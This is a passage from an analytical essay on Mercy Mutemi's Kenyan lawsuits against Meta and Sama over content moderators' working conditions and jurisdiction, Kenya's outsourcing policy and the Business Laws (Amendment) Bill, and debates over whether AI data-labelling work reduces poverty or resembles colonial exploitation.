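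Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority to hear the moderators' cases against it because it was a foreign company with neither a real nor a virtual presence in Kenya. It also argued that the Kenyan constitution did not apply to it. Mutemi replied that a company can operate fully in a country without an office there. She cited an Australian judgment against the American games company Valve, which had many online customers in Australia and earned significant revenue from them.

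On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed both of Meta's appeals without settling the dispute over Meta's presence in Kenya. The judges said that whether Meta did virtual business in Kenya, whether the alleged violations took place there and whether it employed the moderators were questions of fact that needed a full hearing. Meta had also not filed a sworn statement to support its version.

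Mutemi told Cockerell that the Court of Appeal had affirmed that "digital workspaces are adequate anchors of jurisdiction", meaning a court could act based on where a remote employee was working. A labour judge had written that it did not matter whether the violations happened in a physical or a virtual space. The Court of Appeal ruled more narrowly, finding no error in his ruling but not adopting that principle itself. It let the moderators go to trial, where Meta can still dispute the facts.

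The ruling in the Ethiopian case bears more directly on her theory. Meta argued that the dispute was about a contract, because users accept terms of service that send disputes to US courts. It also said it had no employees in Kenya, only a contractor whose work had ended in 2023. On 3 April 2025 the High Court of Kenya, in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), refused to strike out the petition. The judge said that acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya might affect human rights in other countries, and that his court could consider this.

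He then asked the Chief Justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges, as the petitioners had requested. The questions he identified for the bench included whether Facebook's algorithms are intentionally biased between regions and how far the court's authority extends over digital decisions made in Kenya that cause harm elsewhere. Mutemi therefore overstated the ruling when she said on Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the court had ruled it "doesn't matter where the effect is felt", because the larger bench still has to decide how far that principle applies.

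Neither ruling found Meta liable for anything. Because their theory is based on decisions made in Kenya, the rulings also give companies a reason to avoid it by having those decisions made elsewhere.

### The cases in 2026

The moderators' cases have moved slowly. Meta planned to appeal to the Supreme Court and asked the labour court to wait, but Justice Mathews Nduma refused, according to Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reported that rulings due on 12 February 2026 did not come.

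In April the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination. She had said in a sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The moderators call these claims misleading. The order matters for Mutemi's account of the outsourcing chain because that account depends on Meta having controlled the work. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. Mutemi said the ruling "finally opens the door" to a day in court, but the judges had not yet set a hearing date, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

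The Ethiopian case, filed four years earlier, was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. The petitioners wanted to add new evidence and Meta opposed this, Gathimba reported the day before the hearing. Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

### Whether paid work can be colonial

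The main objection to Mutemi's comparison is that Big Tech's role in Kenya differs greatly from colonial rule. Colonial governments took land and labour by force, and their subjects could not vote them out. Sama's workers applied for their jobs, received wages and could resign. Kenya makes its own labour laws, and its courts have repeatedly rejected Meta's attempts to avoid a trial.

In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias accept that what they call data colonialism lacks the violence of historical colonialism, but argue that it serves the same function of taking resources from people for profit. That shared function makes the comparison possible, but also so broad that it could cover a good deal of ordinary business.

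Mutemi questions how voluntary the work is. She and OpenAI use almost the same standard. The company told ITWeb Africa that labelling should be done "willingly", and she told Cockerell that only people who willingly want such jobs should be doing them. They disagree about whether the Kenyan workers did the work willingly. If a job was advertised as administrative, a signed contract is weak evidence that the worker agreed to watch killings. But some moderators knew what they were applying for, so deception cannot explain every case.

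Her case for those workers relies on their lack of alternatives. Many support their families and cannot afford to leave a job that is making them ill. Moderators from abroad had even less freedom, because many lost their work permits when Sama's centre closed, as Nothias notes. But poverty pushes people into bad jobs all over the world, often with local employers. The lack of alternatives shows that the workers were easy to exploit, which is a serious charge in itself, but not that the exploitation was colonial.

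Her comparison with colonialism is strongest where she connects the workers' weak position with the outsourcing chain. A foreign company sets the rules and takes most of the gain, while arguing that courts in the workers' own country have no authority over it, an argument a local employer could not make. If Mutemi wins on jurisdiction, Kenya's relationship with Meta will look less colonial than she says it does now.

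She also rejects the companies' claim that the jobs lift people out of poverty. She told Cockerell that a worker who becomes too ill to work loses an income, and relatives who depended on it have to provide care. This is a good answer where the work causes lasting illness, but it does not apply to someone who labels street scenes for a few years and leaves in good health. Mutemi does not want to send such jobs away, and she would even accept dangerous work in Kenya if companies provided proper care and respected the workers' rights.

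## The "Silicon Savannah" and what she wants for Kenya

Kenya got the nickname "Silicon Savannah" when M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone, spread across the country and Kenya began to present itself as Africa's technology leader. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech, Mutemi said she disliked the name and had spent the past couple of years asking what it meant as policy, such as whether Kenya would build its own infrastructure or produce an African social media giant. She concluded that the government takes it to mean Kenya should be "the backbone of the Silicon Valley", doing the work that helps American companies succeed.

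She told Cockerell that Silicon Valley has caused too many problems to be a good model for Kenya's development. She said on the podcast that the supposed capital of African technology has become "the capital city of abuse". In her view, Silicon Valley companies treat Kenya's ambition as an invitation to send over dangerous work they do not want done in the United States.

The mobile money boom is an awkward example for her, because Kenyans themselves used M-Pesa, which was much closer to the industry she wants. She acknowledged that Kenya has good connectivity, online government services and some technology that other countries have adopted, but called these small successes. She also put "homegrown" in quotation marks when she mentioned Safaricom, which runs M-Pesa, presumably because it is partly foreign-owned.

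Her description of the work is too broad. She told Cockerell that labelling by its nature involves a lot of harmful content, but some labelling work is harmless. The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025) describes a Nairobi firm, CloudFactory, that helps foreign clients track shoplifters, monitor lung damage from Covid-19 and identify whales. CloudFactory began in Kenya in 2014 with simple tasks such as transcription and has taken on a wide range of AI work since 2024. An outsourcing firm can therefore win more advanced contracts over time, although its employees may still learn too little to build their own technology.

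### The government's case

Kenya badly needs jobs. About a million young people enter the job market every year, and youth unemployment is as high as 67 per cent, according to CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*. The rate depends heavily on whether casual work counts as employment. Few governments in this position would turn away foreign companies offering wages. President William Ruto has offered them financial incentives, and officials have courted Microsoft, Google, Apple and Intel.

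The government has also promised a million digital jobs, which Mutemi says it expects to create through outsourcing. The Star put the outsourcing workforce at about 35,000 in July 2025 and cited the consultancy Genesis's estimate that it could reach 100,000 within three or four years with the right government help. That would still be only a tenth of the promised million, and about the number of young Kenyans who start looking for work every five weeks. "Digital jobs" can also include online freelancing, so they need not all come from outsourcing.

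Mutemi's main reply, which she gave to Cockerell, is that announcing 10,000 more jobs is not enough if nobody asks what the jobs are or how the government will protect the people doing them. Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025), a call to action for data workers, raises a similar concern about the government's plan, noting that many workers barely earn more than the minimum wage.

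Some Kenyan critics think politics discourages such questions. The journalist Odanga Madung told Hendrix (2025), in *Technology, Labor Rights, and Political Power in Kenya and Across Africa*, that the outsourcing industry had aligned itself with politicians' ambitions, because the digital jobs Ruto promises are the ones workers are fighting to improve. Madung also recalled that Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, spoke at Ruto's first Independence Day celebration as president. The celebration was in December 2022, the week Mutemi filed the Ethiopian case. Clegg's speech shows that Meta was close to the government, but not that it received favours.

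In the same conversation, Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, who runs the Kenyan youth organisation Siasa Place, said the government was consulting the public on a national outsourcing policy. She thought the draft still favoured business over workers.

### The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill

The government's most important proposal for these workers is a bill that the Senate published in November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal let the moderators' cases against Meta proceed. The text is available in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), on a Kenyan site that tracks parliament. Most of the bill concerns foreign investment, housing, land and counterfeit goods. Three clauses would change labour law:

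- Clause 10 would add people who work for outsourcing firms, remotely or on site, to the Employment Act's definition of an employee.
- Clause 11 would make an outsourcing firm responsible for any claim an employee brings over the employment contract. The firm could not defend itself by arguing that another company benefited from the work. It would also have to provide the tools for the job, even if the client owns them.
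- Clause 12 would extend workplace safety law to the same employees and to remote workplaces.

National Assembly Majority Leader Kimani Ichung'wah presented the changes as overdue. He told lawmakers that the current Act assumes an appointment letter, a contract and a physical workplace, which makes it hard for companies to engage remote workers (Rotich, 2026, *Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers*). He argued that updating it would open up more jobs. He treated the appointment letter as outdated, but a letter describing the job would be valuable evidence for someone who says a recruiter misled them. The bill would not abolish written contracts.

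The Oversight Lab objects that the bill would give companies like Meta immunity. No clause does so explicitly, and a court could still find both a client and its contractor liable. But the wording would help a client deny liability. The bill defines an employer as someone who has entered into a contract of service, and Meta says it never signed one with the moderators. A labour judge had called Meta the moderators' "true employer" partly because they used Facebook's software. That reasoning would be weaker if the law made the contractor responsible for providing tools that the client owns.

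Clause 11 would also do little to solve the problem Mutemi describes. Workers can already sue the outsourcing firm, but they struggle to hold its client liable. The clause would not affect claims by Facebook users such as the Ethiopian petitioners, because they had no employment contract.

In TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*, a commercial lawyer says the bill's rules on tools and liability could deter large outsourcing firms. The African Mirror's *Africa’s data workers are being exploited by foreign tech firms* welcomes the same liability rule for bringing some accountability and recommends similar measures to other African governments. The rule could well help employees of a small contractor that tries to blame its client, while leaving Meta's position unchanged or stronger.

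Tech workers, supported by the Lab, challenged the bill in the High Court in 2025. The 35 petitioners, who included content moderators and ride-hailing workers, argued that the Senate had passed it without proper public consultation. *Tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* (Nderi, 2025) reports that they also said Meta and Sama had lobbied for protection after losing their appeal. The petitioners said Ruto announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the Majority Leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments. The bill's timing is consistent with lobbying but does not prove it.

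Justice Bahati Mwamuye dismissed the petition in June 2026. *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026) reports that he ruled it premature because a bill still before the National Assembly is not yet a law that a court can review. The court therefore did not test the lobbying claims.

Sources differ on the bill's status, probably because parliament considered two bills with the same title. The other, National Assembly Bill 49, mainly concerns banks and lenders and became law on 11 December 2024, according to Mzalendo and the official bill tracker of the National Assembly of Kenya (2026). Even Kipruto's article describes the workers' bill as mainly about banking and microfinance, which fits Bill 49.

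Senate Bill 51, the workers' bill, does not appear to be law, as Mzalendo's page for it lists no presidential assent. It had its third reading in the Senate on 7 August 2025. By July 2026 it had reached its second reading in the National Assembly, where debate was due to resume on 28 July. The Assembly could still amend the three labour clauses, as gig workers' leaders have asked, but the bill would then have to return to the Senate.

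### Whether the jobs reduce poverty

Sama presents itself as an ethical company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty, as Perrigo reported in TIME. It told CBS News that its pay was fair for the region. This argument is serious because someone who moves from no income to a regular wage may be much better off, even if an American would find the wage shockingly low. Sama's lowest salary has since risen, but remains below independent estimates of what a worker with dependants needs.

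Mutemi answers that work which leaves people too ill to earn makes their families poorer in the long run. Secrecy and shame make it harder to get help. She told Cockerell about a client who had never told their parents what the job was, because the client could not explain spending every day watching such material.

She also objects to how companies recruit. On Radio Generation, she said firms that claim to target people from poor backgrounds are really looking for people desperate enough to accept any conditions, as Owuor reports. In her view, companies see these workers as easy to replace because they can always find more in the slums.

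Her criticism of the motive for recruiting poor people goes further than her evidence, since a company that wanted to reduce poverty would also recruit them. A better test of whether a company wants to help or exploit its workers is whether they can refuse a harmful task or complain without losing their jobs. Workers told Fairwork that they feared retaliation, which suggests that many cannot.

Not all the workers were from slums or poorly educated. Naftali Wambalo, who sorted violent and sexual material for Sama, has a degree in mathematics, according to CBS News. Madung told Hendrix that some moderators have master's degrees or doctorates. These examples support Mutemi's broader point that people accept this work because they have few alternatives, but weaken her claim that companies deliberately seek out the poorest.

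Neither side has shown how these jobs affect poverty overall. Doing so would require following former workers for several years and comparing them with similar people the firms never hired. The effect would probably differ between a Facebook moderator with severe PTSD and a labeller who spent two years identifying whales.

### The Sama layoffs and the risk of losing jobs

Lawsuits and stricter rules could drive this work out of Kenya and leave the people Mutemi wants to protect without jobs. Wako-Ojiwa, who supports the workers, told CBS News that companies often close and move to a neighbouring country when people push for better protection. In March 2024, as workers began to complain publicly, the labelling platform Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked them out of their accounts. Many other countries, including India and the Philippines, compete for the same contracts.

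Mutemi's own account of the Facebook moderators partly supports this objection. If the mass dismissals of 2023 were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, as she says, then the lawsuit led to those job losses, although the company that retaliated would be to blame. People deciding whether to sue still have to consider that risk.

Sama's layoffs in April 2026 had a different cause. Meta had ended its contract with the company after Swedish newspapers reported on the smart-glasses footage, and The Next Web directly linked the 1,108 redundancy notices to the lost contract. CBS News had earlier put Sama's Kenyan workforce at more than 3,000, so the notices may have covered about a third of it.

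Outsource Accelerator, an industry news site, also attributes Sama's layoffs to the loss of a single foreign client's contract. It mentions them alongside job cuts at Meta, Amazon and other companies that cite productivity gains from AI. Automation may be reducing demand for some labelling, but the lost contract better explains why Sama cut so many jobs at once.

Public scrutiny probably contributed to the layoffs. No new labour law caused them, since the Senate's bill was still pending. Before the layoffs, newspapers exposed the footage, and the Lab then asked Kenya's data protection regulator to investigate. The case shows that investigating a client can lead to layoffs at its contractor. But if everyone had stayed silent to protect those jobs, the people in the footage would not have learned who was watching them.

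On Radio Generation, Mutemi blamed the layoffs on a "poorly structured foundation" for AI training work in Kenya. She said companies use workers for a short time and dismiss them, and the same thing happens when the next kind of work arrives. This explains why losing one client did so much damage. Even when global demand for AI training is high, a labeller's job depends on a particular contract, which the client can end without negotiating with the workers.

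Better labour rules could have given workers longer notice or more compensation, though they would not have forced Meta to keep using Sama. A contractor with more clients could have moved some of the workers to other projects. Defenders of the government's approach could conclude instead that Kenya should make itself more attractive to foreign clients. That might bring in more contracts, but it would not make any single contract more secure.

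The risk of driving jobs away also depends on how much each protection costs companies. Telling applicants that they will watch violent videos costs very little, and Sama stayed in Kenya after changing its overtime policy in response to Fairwork's criticism. Making Meta liable for its contractors' workers could cost far more. Kenya can adopt the cheaper protections on its own, but Wako-Ojiwa argues that labour laws also need to change in other countries, so that companies cannot escape them by moving.

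### What she asks for

Mutemi wants Kenya to keep the work, including the dangerous work, but on better terms than companies now offer.

Her clearest demand is that employers warn people before recruiting them. Employers should name the client, say that the job involves content moderation, and explain that it may be dangerous, so that only people who still want the job take it. Any recruiter could follow these rules, and an inspector could check a job advertisement against them.

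She also wants companies such as Meta, TikTok and OpenAI to have a presence in Kenya, so that someone can be held accountable when things go wrong. In court she argues that Meta is answerable even without a Kenyan office. The two positions are compatible, since a local office would make it easier to serve legal papers and collect compensation. She has not said how large a company's Kenyan business should be before it has to open an office.

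Her demands on workers' rights mostly follow from her clients' complaints. She wants employers to stop busting unions, firing people who raise concerns and blacklisting workers. Kenyan courts can judge such claims case by case, but she has said less about how a regulator would detect a secret blacklist before anyone sues.

Mutemi calls for an "appropriate level of care" but does not specify maximum hours with violent material, minimum counselling or how long treatment should continue after a job ends. She asks for "decent salaries" without naming a figure or saying whether the benchmark should be the legal minimum, a living wage or what the client pays workers in its home country. These details determine how much her proposals would cost, and so how likely companies are to leave.

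Skill transfer is the least developed of her demands, even though her criticism of the Silicon Savannah depends on it. She wants workers to learn how AI works, local companies to benefit, and Kenya to gain the skills to develop its own AI. She has not said who should provide the training, who should pay for it or how Kenya would build an industry with trained labellers.

One possible starting point is a test in the Senate's bill, which her organisation opposes. Officials deciding whether a foreign investment benefits Kenya would have to consider whether Kenyans gain jobs and new skills or modern technology, and how much tax it brings in. The test would apply to investors seeking a certificate, who could include an outsourcing firm opening an office in Nairobi. It would probably not apply to a client like Meta that buys labelling from a contractor and makes no investment of its own.
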